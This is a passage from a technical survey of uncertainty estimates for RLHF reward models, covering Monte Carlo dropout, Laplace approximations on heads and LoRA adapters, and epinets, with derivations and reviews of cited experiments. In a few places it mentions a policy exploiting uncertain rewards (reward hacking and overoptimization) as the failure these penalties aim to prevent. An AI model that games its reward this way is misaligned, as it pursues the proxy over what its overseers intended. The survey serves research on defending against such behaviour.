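The first term measures how badly the masked networks fit the data on average. Sampling one random mask per training example gives an unbiased estimate of it, which dropout training already computes. With a Gaussian prior, the second term is approximately a penalty on squared weights, known as weight decay. So a network trained with dropout and weight decay defines an approximate posterior, and each random mask gives a sample from it.

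The argument assumes dropout before every weight layer and ties the weight decay λ to the prior and the number of training examples N. Gal and Ghahramani's formula is $\lambda = (1-\delta)\,l^2/(2N\tau)$, where $l$ sets the width of the prior and $\tau$ is the precision of the observation noise. A developer who tunes λ for accuracy therefore chooses a prior unintentionally. Even with the right λ, the closest distribution of this form may not be very close to the posterior.

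Gal and Ghahramani illustrated the method on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Far beyond the end of the data, a network with five hidden layers made an absurd prediction with or without dropout masks at prediction time, but with the masks it also produced a wide error bar. The width depended heavily on the network's design. For a version with a different activation function, they plotted eight standard deviations instead of two to make the uncertainty visible.

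### Does the spread shrink with more data?

A posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the dropout distribution does not change when every example in the dataset is duplicated. Training minimizes an average loss, which duplication does not affect, so the learned weights stay the same. They call the result "somewhat contrived", and one can object that it keeps the weight decay fixed, whereas the variational argument reduces it as the dataset grows.

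A linear example gets around that objection. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, solves dropout exactly for linear regression with the correct scaling of the prior. Take the earlier example with a single weight, where the prior and the noise both had variance 1. After N observations with average $\bar v$, the exact posterior has standard deviation $1/\sqrt{N+1}$. Dropout sets the weight to $m$ with probability 1 − δ and to zero otherwise, and the best value of $m$ gives

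$$m = \frac{N\bar v}{N+1}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = |m|\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

At a dropout rate of 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.3 times the size of the weight:

| Observations | Exact posterior | Dropout, average 2 | Dropout, average 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.316 | 0.540 | 0.054 |
| 99 | 0.100 | 0.594 | 0.059 |
| 9,999 | 0.010 | 0.600 | 0.060 |

The dropout spread grows slightly with more data because the weight moves away from zero. With no data, $m$ and the dropout spread are both zero, while the exact spread is 1.

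For a reward penalty, how a model's uncertainty compares between features matters more than how it changes as the dataset grows. Suppose that one feature of a response appeared in 9,999 observations and another in only 9, that no observation contained both, and that both averages are 2. The rows of the table then apply to the two weights separately. Dropout gives the common feature a slightly larger standard deviation than the rare one, when it should be about 30 times smaller. A policy that moved towards the rare feature would therefore get no extra penalty.

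*BFBrain* (2023), a physics application of the method, describes the same problem in neural networks, which at a fixed dropout rate can reduce their predictive variance only by shrinking their weights.

### Learning the dropout rate

The usual reply is that the rate should depend on the data. A developer can try several rates and keep the one that does best on held-out examples, but each rate requires another training run. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) replaces the zeros and ones of the mask with random numbers that vary smoothly with the rate, so gradient descent can learn the rate along with the weights. In the linear example this fixes the problem in the limit, because *Deep Insights* shows that the best dropout rate goes to zero as data accumulate, and the spread also goes to zero.

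Osband and colleagues accept that learning the dropout rate improves the approximation, but point out that nothing guarantees how quickly it improves or how close it comes to exact inference. In the experiments in *Deep Insights*, the variational objective and the likelihood of test data favored similar rates at two of three assumed noise levels. At the third, the objective favored a rate of 0.5 over no dropout, but the test data were more likely under the network without dropout. With a thousand times as much data, the two measures agreed again.

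One suggested explanation is that the prior dominates when the dataset is small relative to the model. The objective contains a term that pulls the dropout rate towards 0.5, and this term grows with the number of units. This is worrying for a reward model with billions of parameters and perhaps 60,000 comparisons, although nobody seems to have tested it at that scale. A learned rate also usually applies to a whole layer, so it cannot give familiar and rare features in that layer the different spreads they need.

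### Adding masks to a language model

Gal and Ghahramani presented Monte Carlo dropout as a way to get uncertainty estimates from networks that already used dropout. Many large language models are pretrained without it. If dropout masks are first applied to such a model at prediction time, they damage a network that never learned to work with missing units, and the spread of its predictions mainly reflects this fragility. The developer therefore has to introduce the masks during fine-tuning.

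With LoRA, fine-tuning software often applies the dropout mask only to the adapter's input. The adapted layer computes $W_0x + BA(b\odot x)$, where $b$ is the mask after rescaling and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. The frozen part $W_0x$ does not vary with the mask. If the adapter contributes almost nothing for some unusual response, every mask gives nearly the same reward, and the reward looks certain for the same reason as in a LoRA ensemble.

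Applying dropout throughout the backbone follows the variational argument more closely. Each sampled set of masks produces a different embedding, and the differences pass through many nonlinear layers, so the spread of the predicted rewards can depend on the response in complicated ways. However, fine-tuning then has to adapt the whole network to the masks.

A mask on the embedding alone, just before a linear head, is much cheaper, since the backbone runs only once. It is also simple enough to work out without any sampling. With $w_j$ and $z_j$ for the entries of the head's weights and the embedding, the variance of the reward over masks is exactly

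$$u^2 = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_j w_j^2 z_j^2.$$

The training data affect this formula only through the weights. If the data carry no information about an entry of the embedding, weight decay pushes that entry's weight towards zero, and the entry adds nothing to the uncertainty. An exact posterior would keep the full prior uncertainty about that weight.

Changing δ in the formula multiplies every response's standard deviation by the same factor. *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (2020) suggests adjusting the dropout rate on held-out data after training, for a variant of dropout that uses Gaussian noise. When the mask is applied only before the head, this adjustment can correct the overall scale of the uncertainties but does not change how responses rank by uncertainty.

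### A reward model inside the policy

The main use of dropout with human preferences does not involve a separate reward model. It relies on direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues that trains the policy on comparisons directly. DPO starts from the objective with the KL penalty, whose best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

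where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained and minimizes the usual preference loss. The log-ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's, multiplied by β, is called the implicit reward. At β = 0.1, for example, a response has an implicit reward of 1 when the trained policy makes it about 22,000 times as likely as the reference policy does.

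If dropout masks make the policy's log-probabilities vary, they make the implicit reward vary too. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, used this variation to decide which prompts were worth labeling. They preferred to use uncertainty from the model that makes the decisions rather than from a separate proxy. *ActiveDPO* (2025) similarly argued that different language models need different preference data.

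Mehta and colleagues added a dropout layer with a rate of 0.05 before the penultimate linear layer and kept it active during supervised fine-tuning. For each token of a response, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over several dropout masks, although their printed formula for the standard deviation does not subtract the mean. They set upper and lower bounds four standard deviations above and below the mean.

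The estimated uncertainty of a response depends heavily on how the token uncertainties combine. In the version of the method for existing datasets, the bounds sum the tokens' standard deviations, which is right only if the errors are perfectly correlated. A separate check in the same paper sums the variances, which assumes independent errors. For 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 0.05 each, the first rule gives a standard deviation of 5 for the whole response and the second gives 0.5. It would be safer to sum the token log-probabilities under each dropout mask, using the same mask for every token, and take the standard deviation of the totals.

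### What the method achieved

In the main experiments, the algorithm converted these bounds into bounds on the probability that a response would beat one from the fine-tuned reference model. It then selected, from each batch of 96 prompts, the 32 with the largest gap between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound. GPT-4o-mini supplied the preferences in place of people, and GPT-4o judged the trained policies.

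Mehta and colleagues compared this with random selection in eight combinations of model and dataset. The models were GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B, the largest, which was trained on Reddit discussions and instructions for writing haiku. With a limited number of labels, they report improvements over the baselines that reached more than 13%, mostly in the later part of training. They describe the results as noisy because they had the resources for only a few runs of each experiment.

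The selection rule also affects results, so doing better than random selection does not show that dropout measures uncertainty well. In additional experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, their rule did better than one that picked the prompts with the most variable log-probabilities.

A more direct test used 20,560 clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The log-probabilities of wrong answers varied more across masks than those of right answers, at least when the model chose to answer, and Mehta and colleagues took this as a sign that the estimates were "somewhat meaningful". Part of the difference could arise because the log-probabilities of unlikely answers vary more even when the masks disturb every score equally. With two possible tokens, changing the gap between their scores by 0.1 changes a token's log-probability by about 0.001 if its probability is 99%, and by about 0.1 if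 its probability is 1%.

### No clear case of a dropout penalty

An uncertainty estimate that helps to choose which prompts to label may still be too poor for penalizing rewards. A badly chosen prompt wastes a label, but that label then corrects the model. When the penalty on a bad response is too small, no label corrects the error, and training makes the response more likely.

No published experiment appears to use dropout uncertainty to penalize uncertain rewards from a language reward model with billions of parameters. In its survey of earlier work, *RewardUQ* names two uses of Monte Carlo dropout, one by Mehta and colleagues and another that weights preference examples by their estimated quality. It lists neither among the works that penalize uncertain rewards.

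Closely related work uses uncertainty penalties, but with estimates that don't come from Monte Carlo dropout. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a penalty to the DPO loss, and *RewardUQ* classifies that paper's uncertainty estimates as LoRA ensembles. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) mention dropout among earlier approaches, but estimate uncertainty from ten separately trained 2-billion-parameter reward models or from intervals that language models give when prompted.

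## Laplace approximation on the last layer

Monte Carlo dropout can give a rare feature and a common one nearly the same uncertainty, because the training data affect that uncertainty only through the fitted weights. The last-layer Laplace approximation uses the training comparisons more directly. The developer freezes the backbone, fits the linear head once, and then calculates how far the head's weights could move before the model fit those comparisons noticeably worse.

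### From the loss to a Gaussian

The reward is $w^\top z$, as before. For comparison $i$, let $d_i$ be the chosen response's embedding minus the rejected one's, so $w^\top d_i$ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. The prior on the weights is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$ in every direction. The prior precision $\lambda$ is large if the developer expects small weights.

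Apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior is

$$J(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma(w^\top d_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

The first term is the preference loss summed over N comparisons, and the second is ordinary weight decay. Training the head with weight decay therefore already finds the most probable weights, $\hat w$. The function has only one minimum, and the Laplace approximation takes its uncertainty from the shape of the loss around it:

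$$J(w) \approx J(\hat w) + \tfrac12 (w-\hat w)^\top H\,(w-\hat w).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$ at $\hat w$. The expansion has no first-order term because the gradient is zero at the minimum, so the head must be trained to convergence before the formula applies. Since the posterior is proportional to $e^{-J}$, the quadratic expansion of $J$ approximates it as a Gaussian with mean $\hat w$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss curves steeply.

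For the Bradley–Terry loss, the Hessian is simple. The first derivative of $-\log\sigma(t)$ is $\sigma(t)-1$, and the second is $\sigma'(t)=\sigma(t)(1-\sigma(t))$. This gives

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma'(\hat w^\top d_i)\,d_i d_i^\top + \lambda I.$$

The factor $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid at the predicted lead. It is 0.25 when the model scores two responses equally, 0.20 at a lead of 1, and 0.007 at a lead of 5. A comparison whose predicted outcome is nearly certain therefore adds very little to $H$. The labels affect $H$ only through $\hat w$, since swapping the chosen and rejected responses flips the sign of $d_i$ but changes neither the slope nor $d_id_i^\top$.

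### The variance of a reward and of a lead

The reward is linear in the weights, so its variance follows directly from their covariance. The same goes for the lead of one response over another:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_1) = z_1^\top H^{-1} z_1, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(r_1-r_2) = (z_1-z_2)^\top H^{-1}(z_1-z_2).$$

Preference data can reduce the variance of every difference in reward between responses to the same prompt, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the variance of an individual response's reward. Suppose one entry of the embedding represents the topic of the prompt and equals 3 for every response to it. This entry cancels in every embedding difference $d_i$, so the variance of its weight stays at $1/\lambda$ however many comparisons the developer collects. With $\lambda=1$, this entry adds 9 to the variance of each reward but doesn't affect the variance of the differences.

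The shared variance of 9 also hides differences in uncertainty between responses. If the rest of the embedding gives two responses standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.0, their total standard deviations are 3.01 and 3.16. A developer who subtracted the standard deviation from each reward would penalize the two responses almost equally.

*RewardUQ* computes the variance of each reward separately. To bound the probability of a preference, it combines the upper bound on one response's reward with the lower bound on the other's, which amounts to adding the two rewards' standard deviations. The sum is never smaller than the standard deviation of the lead, and it can be much larger. In the topic example, the sum is 6.17, while the standard deviation of the lead is at most 1.2.

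Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, avoid this problem by defining uncertainty on the difference between two embeddings. GRPO uses a response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, so the relevant difference is between the response's embedding and the group's average embedding. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the length of this difference to calculate the smallest change in the head that could flip the sign of the advantage. Their formula is equivalent to replacing $H$ with the identity matrix. It needs no training data, but it treats a direction with 10,000 comparisons the same as a direction with none.

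### An example with two features

Take an embedding with two entries and a prior precision of 1. In each of 100 comparisons, the responses differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. The response with more of the first feature wins 73 times. Setting the derivative of $J$ to zero gives

$$100\,\sigma(w_1) + w_1 = 73,$$

and the solution is about 0.95. Without the prior it would be $\log(73/27)$, or 0.99.

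The slope of the sigmoid at 0.95 is about 0.20, so the Hessian entry for the first weight is about 21.1, of which 1 comes from the prior. The standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{21.1}$, or 0.22. The second weight has a fitted value of 0 and a Hessian entry of 1, so its standard deviation is 1, the same as under the prior.

Two new responses that differ by −0.5 in the first feature and by 0.87 in the second have a predicted lead of −0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.87, so the data do not show which is better. Das and colleagues use these directions to prove that labeling randomly chosen prompts can fail. In their construction, almost every prompt varies only in the first feature. Random sampling probably misses the one exception, and the fitted reward model then scores the wrong response to that prompt higher. The large standard deviation of the lead is a warning of this mistake that the reward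 alone does not provide.

### Leaving out the slopes

The practical algorithm of Das and colleagues replaces $H$ with a simpler matrix that leaves out the slopes:

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i d_i^\top + \lambda I.$$

They do this to save computation while collecting data. Each new batch of labels changes the fitted weights, and with them the slope for every earlier comparison, so $H$ must be recomputed from the whole dataset, whereas updating $V$ only requires adding the new products. *RewardUQ* also uses this unweighted Hessian to keep its evaluation practical, but it trains on fixed datasets, so it would need to compute the slopes only once, after fitting the head.

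Because the slope is never more than 1/4, leaving it out makes the contribution of the data at least four times too large. Where the data dominate the prior, the standard deviation is at most half of what it should be. In the example, the Hessian entry for the first weight becomes 101 instead of 21.1, and its standard deviation 0.10 instead of 0.22. The standard deviation of the second weight stays at 1.

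Rescaling can repair the error completely if every comparison has the same slope $s$. In that case,

$$H = s\Big(\sum_i d_id_i^\top + \frac{\lambda}{s} I\Big).$$

The developer has to raise the prior term from $\lambda$ to $\lambda/s$ and multiply the resulting standard deviations by $1/\sqrt{s}$. In the example, a prior term of 5.0 and a multiplier of 2.2 restore the correct standard deviations of 0.22 and 1. If the developer applies the multiplier but leaves the prior term at 1, the untested weight has a standard deviation of 2.2.

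Real comparisons have different slopes, and no single multiplier can correct for that. Suppose an embedding has four features, each comparison varies only one of them, and the prior precision is again 1:

| Comparisons for the feature | Fitted weight | Standard deviation with slopes | Without slopes | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, of which 50 won | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| 100, of which 73 won | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 2.2 |
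| 100, all won | 3.36 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 4.9 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A hundred wins out of a hundred show that a feature matters a great deal but leave its exact weight uncertain. The unweighted Hessian does not reflect this uncertainty and gives all three tested features the same standard deviation. This is a serious problem for a penalty on uncertain rewards, because the policy gains most from increasing the feature with the largest fitted weight, and the unweighted Hessian underestimates the uncertainty of that weight most.

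Das and colleagues say that the change of matrix does not affect their theoretical result. Their proof relies on $H$ being at least as large as an unweighted matrix divided by $\kappa$, the largest possible value of one over the slope. That unweighted matrix has a prior term of $\kappa\lambda$, but the practical algorithm uses only $\lambda$. The bound is also loose, because if leads of 5 are possible, $\kappa$ is at least 150 and the correct standard deviation could be up to 12 times the unweighted one.

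In the formulas printed in *RewardUQ*, the fit averages the loss over the comparisons while the Hessian sums it, yet both use the same $\lambda$. Averaging over N comparisons makes the fit equivalent to one with a prior precision of $N\lambda$. With 62,000 comparisons and $\lambda = 0.01$, the fit therefore corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 0.04, but the Hessian corresponds to one of 10. In directions without data, the uncertainty would then be about 250 times what the fit implies. *RewardUQ* also sets its bounds at half a standard deviation for this method, compared with two for dropout. Its standard deviations therefore need a separate check before they are interpreted as posterior standard deviations.

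### Choosing which pairs to label

Researchers have mostly used last-layer uncertainty to select comparisons for labeling. Das and colleagues tested their unweighted matrix this way, choosing the pairs with the most uncertain leads. In an experiment with GPT-2 and movie reviews, a reward model trained on 5% of 5,000 comparisons, selected with this method, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%.

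Das and colleagues also used the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2b, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. The policy trained with selected pairs beat the policy trained with random pairs on about 60% of test prompts. However, they had built the pool of pairs to make selection important. In 4,500 of its 8,000 pairs, the two responses had rewards within 1 of each other.

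In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) computed the exact Hessian for a head with about 512 weights on Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model. For each prompt, their algorithm draws one set of weights from the posterior and picks the response with the highest reward under those weights as the first response. The second response is either another strong candidate or the one whose chance of beating the first is most uncertain, and a coefficient sets the balance between the two. PairRM, an existing reward model, supplied the preferences.

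After 1,400 labels, the reward model's accuracy, averaged over three runs, was 56.1% with randomly chosen pairs and between 57.7% and 59.7% with the Bayesian method. The standard deviation between the random-selection runs was 2.2 percentage points. In a single run with 3,500 labels, accuracy was 54.9% with random selection and 63.5% with the best Bayesian setting. That setting did not use the rule for choosing uncertain opponents, so uncertainty affected only the choice of the first response.

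The results are modest evidence that sampling from the posterior helps collect useful data. Cercola and colleagues call the uncertainty estimates calibrated but did not measure calibration, and they leave the use of uncertainty in policy training to future work.

A newer variant, the variational Bayesian last layer, learns a Gaussian over the final layer's weights during training instead of calculating it afterwards. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compares its own reward model against this and other baselines. The paper measures each method's prediction error on the half of the test examples with the lowest estimated uncertainty. This tests whether a method's uncertainty is lower where its predictions are more accurate, which calibration of the average prediction does not test.

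### What a frozen embedding rules out

The last-layer method treats the embedding as known. If two responses have the same embedding, their reward difference is exactly zero with a standard deviation of zero, even if people would strongly prefer one of them. More uncertainty about the head cannot fix this, because every possible head gives the two responses the same reward.

The method also assumes that the reward changes linearly with each entry of the embedding. In the two-feature example, a pair that differs by 10 in the first feature has a predicted lead of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 2.2. The lead is 4.4 standard deviations from zero, the same as for a pair that differs by 1. If the feature is length, and people like somewhat longer answers but not very long ones, the model will be just as confident that people prefer the very long ones, which would stay ahead even after subtracting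 four standard deviations from their lead.

How much these limits matter depends on the backbone. *RewardUQ* compared methods using a score that rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones. The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings. But with embeddings from generic Qwen 3 models, methods with a fixed backbone did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout, which fine-tune more of the network. The fixed-backbone methods improved considerably with embeddings from Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. $H$ counts only the comparisons used to fit the new head, so it excludes those 26 million pairs.

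A developer can train the backbone first and then apply the Laplace approximation to the head, but the result leaves out uncertainty about the backbone. Cercola and colleagues describe their backbone as frozen, yet they report training its last two layers, with about 6 million parameters. The Gaussian covers about one in 12,000 of those parameters. Training these layers also changes the embeddings of earlier comparisons, which requires recomputing the Hessian after each update.

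### Extending the method to the adapters

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, apply the Laplace approximation to all the LoRA weights. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, starts from an ordinary fine-tuned model and leaves its weights unchanged. Applied to a reward model, it first replaces the network with a linear approximation around the fitted adapter weights $\hat\theta$:

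$$r_\theta(x,y) \approx r_{\hat\theta}(x,y) + g(x,y)^\top(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights. If only a linear head were trainable, $g$ would be the embedding $z$. The earlier variance formulas therefore still work with $g$ in place of $z$. One response's lead over another can now be uncertain even when both have the same embedding, because their gradients with respect to earlier layers can differ.

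The exact Hessian is harder to use here. It includes second derivatives of the network and may have negative curvature in some directions, which would imply a negative variance. Yang and colleagues use the Fisher information instead, which cannot have negative curvature. For the Bradley–Terry loss it is

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma'(m_i)\,(g_{i,c}-g_{i,r})(g_{i,c}-g_{i,r})^\top,$$

where $m_i$ is the predicted lead and the two gradients belong to the chosen and rejected responses. The covariance of the weights is then $(F+\lambda I)^{-1}$. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of Bayesian adapter methods, gives it in this form, while Yang and colleagues print the prior term with the wrong sign.

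With rank-8 adapters on a 7-billion-parameter model, there are about 6 million weights, and $F$ would have 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues make it manageable with a Kronecker factorization. First, they ignore correlations between layers, treating the two matrices of each adapter as separate layers. Then, within a layer, they approximate the curvature as

$$F_{\text{layer}} \approx N\;\overline{aa^\top}\otimes\overline{bb^\top},$$

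where $a$ is the layer's input, $b$ is the gradient with respect to its output, and the bars denote averages over the data. The symbol $\otimes$ means that each entry of the first matrix multiplies a whole copy of the second. This would be accurate if the size and direction of the inputs were unrelated to those of the gradients. In preference data, each comparison contributes the difference between two responses' gradients, so the factorization is rougher than for a single prediction.

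For an 8 by 4,096 adapter matrix, the full curvature has about 1.1 billion entries, while the two factors have 16.8 million and 64 entries. The larger factor is the size of the pretrained weight matrix, and storing it would cancel LoRA's memory savings, so Yang and colleagues store a low-rank version. They also tried keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, but this did not consistently improve calibration, which suggests that correlations between weights matter.

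### Choosing the prior precision

In directions with little data, the prior precision largely determines the uncertainty. One way to choose it is to maximize the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. For p weights, the Laplace approximation to its logarithm is

$$\log p(D) \approx \log p(D\mid\hat\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\hat\theta\|^2 + \frac{p}{2}\log\lambda - \frac12\log\det(F+\lambda I).$$

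With the fitted weights held fixed, the best value satisfies

$$\lambda = \frac{\gamma}{\|\hat\theta\|^2}, \qquad \gamma = \sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{h_j}{h_j+\lambda},$$

where the $h_j$ are the eigenvalues of $F$. The number $\gamma$ counts roughly how many directions the data have determined. In the two-feature example it is 0.95, and the best prior precision is 1.06, close to the assumed value of 1. The untested weight thus gets a standard deviation about as large as the tested weight's fitted value. The formula amounts to assuming that features the data never tested matter about as much as those they did, which is reasonable but impossible to verify from the same data.

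The other way is to choose $\lambda$ by the loss on held-out examples. Yang and colleagues tried both on Llama2-7B, fine-tuned on sets of commonsense questions. They also compared applying the Laplace approximation to all adapters with applying it only to those in the output layer. The table gives the gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, for five of the six question sets:

| Question set | Output layer, no held-out data | All adapters, no held-out data | Output layer, held-out data | All adapters, held-out data |
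|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande (small) | 22.8 | 2.1 | 11.6 | 7.8 |
| Winogrande (medium) | 22.6 | 7.4 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 11.6 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 15.8 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| BoolQ | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Without held-out data, covering all the adapters worked far better than covering the output layer alone. With held-out data, most of that advantage disappeared, and on ARC-Challenge, the sixth set, the output layer alone had the smaller gap, 5.6 against 7.5. The comparison is not exact, because the two settings also used different checkpoints and amounts of training data, but it suggests that much of the last-layer method's poor results came from a badly chosen prior precision rather than from the layers it left out.

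Temperature scaling, which divides all outputs by one constant fitted on held-out data, was also competitive. It had the smallest calibration gap on ARC-Challenge, at 4.6 points. Since one constant contains no information about which answers are unreliable, a small calibration gap does not prove that the Laplace variances are larger for unreliable answers.

Covering all adapters had a larger advantage on unfamiliar questions, where performance is more relevant to overoptimization. Yang and colleagues took a model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, with the prior precision chosen from the training data, and tested it on professional and academic subjects. On health questions, the gap was 34.2 points for the ordinary model, 33.5 for the output-layer version and 17.9 for the full version. On law questions, the gaps were 35.2, 33.6 and 24.7 points, so even the full version remained badly overconfident.

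### Laplace-LoRA and reward models

Scoring a response with Laplace-LoRA requires a forward pass and a gradient for that response. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) names this as an obstacle to using the method where computing resources are limited. Ono and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to extend their sign-flip calculation to all the parameters of a reward model. This required a gradient for every response, which quickly used up the available memory even with relatively small models, so they considered only changes to the head.

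In 2024, Yang and colleagues applied Laplace-LoRA to a 70-million-parameter reward model and penalized uncertain rewards in best-of-n sampling. They calculated each reward's variance separately, so the penalty includes any uncertainty shared by all the responses to a prompt. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) learns a distribution over the adapters during fine-tuning. It scaled to models with 30 billion parameters, but its experiments covered reasoning, language modeling and mathematics, with RLHF left to future work.

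## Epinets and ensembles of small heads

An epinet is a small neural network that takes the embedding as input and produces many slightly different rewards for the same response. Unlike the last-layer Laplace approximation, it doesn't assume that the reward is linear in the embedding. An ensemble of small heads on one backbone does the same with simpler parts, and Google DeepMind has used one in a 9-billion-parameter reward model.

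### A random index as an extra input

An epistemic neural network takes an extra input called the index, a random number or vector $\xi$ drawn from a fixed distribution. In a reward model, the reward becomes $r(x,y,\xi)$. Each value of $\xi$ gives a complete reward function, and the spread of the rewards over many values of $\xi$ is the measure of uncertainty in the reward.

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "epistemic neural network" in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, and it also covers the methods described so far. The index is the member's number in a deep ensemble, the mask in Monte Carlo dropout, and the random draw that picks the head's weights in the Laplace approximation. Osband and colleagues prove that every Bayesian neural network can be written as an epistemic neural network. The reverse is false because the index need not select weights for the original network,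 and an epinet's index does not.

### What a second question adds

A predicted preference of 50% can reflect either divided tastes or missing data. Suppose a reward model gives a bulleted list a 50% chance of beating plain text on each of two prompts. With divided tastes, every index value gives 50%. With missing data, half of the index values might give 90% on both prompts, and the other half 10%. Multiplying the two chances for each index and then averaging over the indices gives the probability of each pair of answers:

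| Answers | Divided tastes | Missing data |
|---|---|---|
| List wins on both prompts | 25% | 41% |
| List wins only on the first | 25% | 9% |
| List wins only on the second | 25% | 9% |
| List loses on both prompts | 25% | 41% |

If the list wins on the first prompt, its chance of winning on the second rises to 82% when the problem is missing data, but stays at 50% when tastes are divided. We can tell these cases apart with joint predictions, which cover several answers together, but not with marginal predictions, which cover one answer at a time.

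This also gives a way to test uncertainty without knowing the true rewards. The joint log loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the whole set of answers. If the missing-data column is right, its expected loss is 1.16, against 1.39 for the divided-tastes column. If tastes are divided, the missing-data column's expected loss rises to 1.65. The marginal loss is 0.69 per answer in every case.

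*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) gives an example of how this affects decisions. A player chooses among options that all pay out half the time at random, except for one that is equally likely to always pay or never pay. The player should try that option once and keep choosing it if it pays. Marginal predictions can't identify this option because they are 50% for every option, but a joint prediction for two plays is enough to do so.

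Two randomly chosen questions usually have little to do with each other, so their joint prediction tests almost nothing. To address this, Osband and colleagues pick two inputs at random and sample ten times from that pair, with replacement. This mostly tests whether the network predicts that repeats of a question will get the same answer, and it gives weaker evidence about uncertainty shared by two different responses.

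### How an epinet works

An epinet adds two terms to the ordinary reward:

$$r(x,y,\xi) = w^\top z + m(\mathrm{sg}[z],\xi)^\top\xi + \alpha\,p(\mathrm{sg}[z],\xi)^\top\xi.$$

The index $\xi$ is a vector of D independent standard normal numbers. The trained part, $m$, is a small network that takes the embedding and the index and returns D numbers, and the formula takes their dot product with $\xi$. The prior function, $p$, usually has the same design, but its random weights never change. The developer chooses its scale, $\alpha$.

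The symbol sg stands for "stop gradient". Training treats the embedding as a constant when it computes the epinet's gradients, so the epinet cannot change the backbone. Osband and colleagues found that this more reliably produced models that did well on new inputs. It also means the backbone has to run only once per response, however many indices the developer draws.

The link to the Laplace approximation is easiest to see if $m$ and $p$ do not depend on the index. The reward is then linear in $\xi$, and its variance is the squared length of $m+\alpha p$. If that vector equals $H^{-1/2}z$, the variance is $z^\top H^{-1}z$, as in the Laplace approximation. A real epinet can represent more complicated uncertainty, but it has to learn that uncertainty, and no formula guarantees that the result is the posterior. *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*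 (2024) calls the epinet a heuristic. Two responses with the same embedding also still get the same reward for every index.

### Why the prior function is needed

Training minimizes the usual preference loss, averaged over indices, plus weight decay:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[-\sum_{i}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{i,c},\xi)-r(x_i,y_{i,r},\xi)\big)\Big] + \lambda\|\theta\|^2.$$

In practice, the developer averages over a few random indices at each step.

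The preference loss is convex, so it penalizes disagreement between indices. If every index gives the chosen response a lead of 2, the loss is 0.13. If half of them give a lead of 0 and half a lead of 4, the mean lead is the same but the loss is 0.36. Without a prior function, training would therefore remove the index's effect on the training comparisons. On other inputs the effect would stay small, because the trained part usually starts with outputs near zero and weight decay keeps them there, so the reward model would look certain about everything.

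The prior function gives each index its own random reward function from the start. The trained part learns to cancel these differences on the training comparisons. Far from the training data, nothing trains it to cancel them, so predictions still vary between indices. The size of this variation depends largely on the prior scale $\alpha$. In experiments by Osband and colleagues, joint predictions got worse when $\alpha$ was too large or too small.

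They also prove that a linear epinet converges to the exact posterior as D grows, but the proof requires adding random noise to every observation, with a different value for each index. Without the noise, the spread is too small, as it is in an ensemble of linear models. For preference comparisons, the developer can instead leave out a random part of the data for each index. Osband and colleagues skip this for images, whose labels are nearly free of noise. Preference labels are much noisier, yet neither of the reward-model studies described below mentions adding noise.

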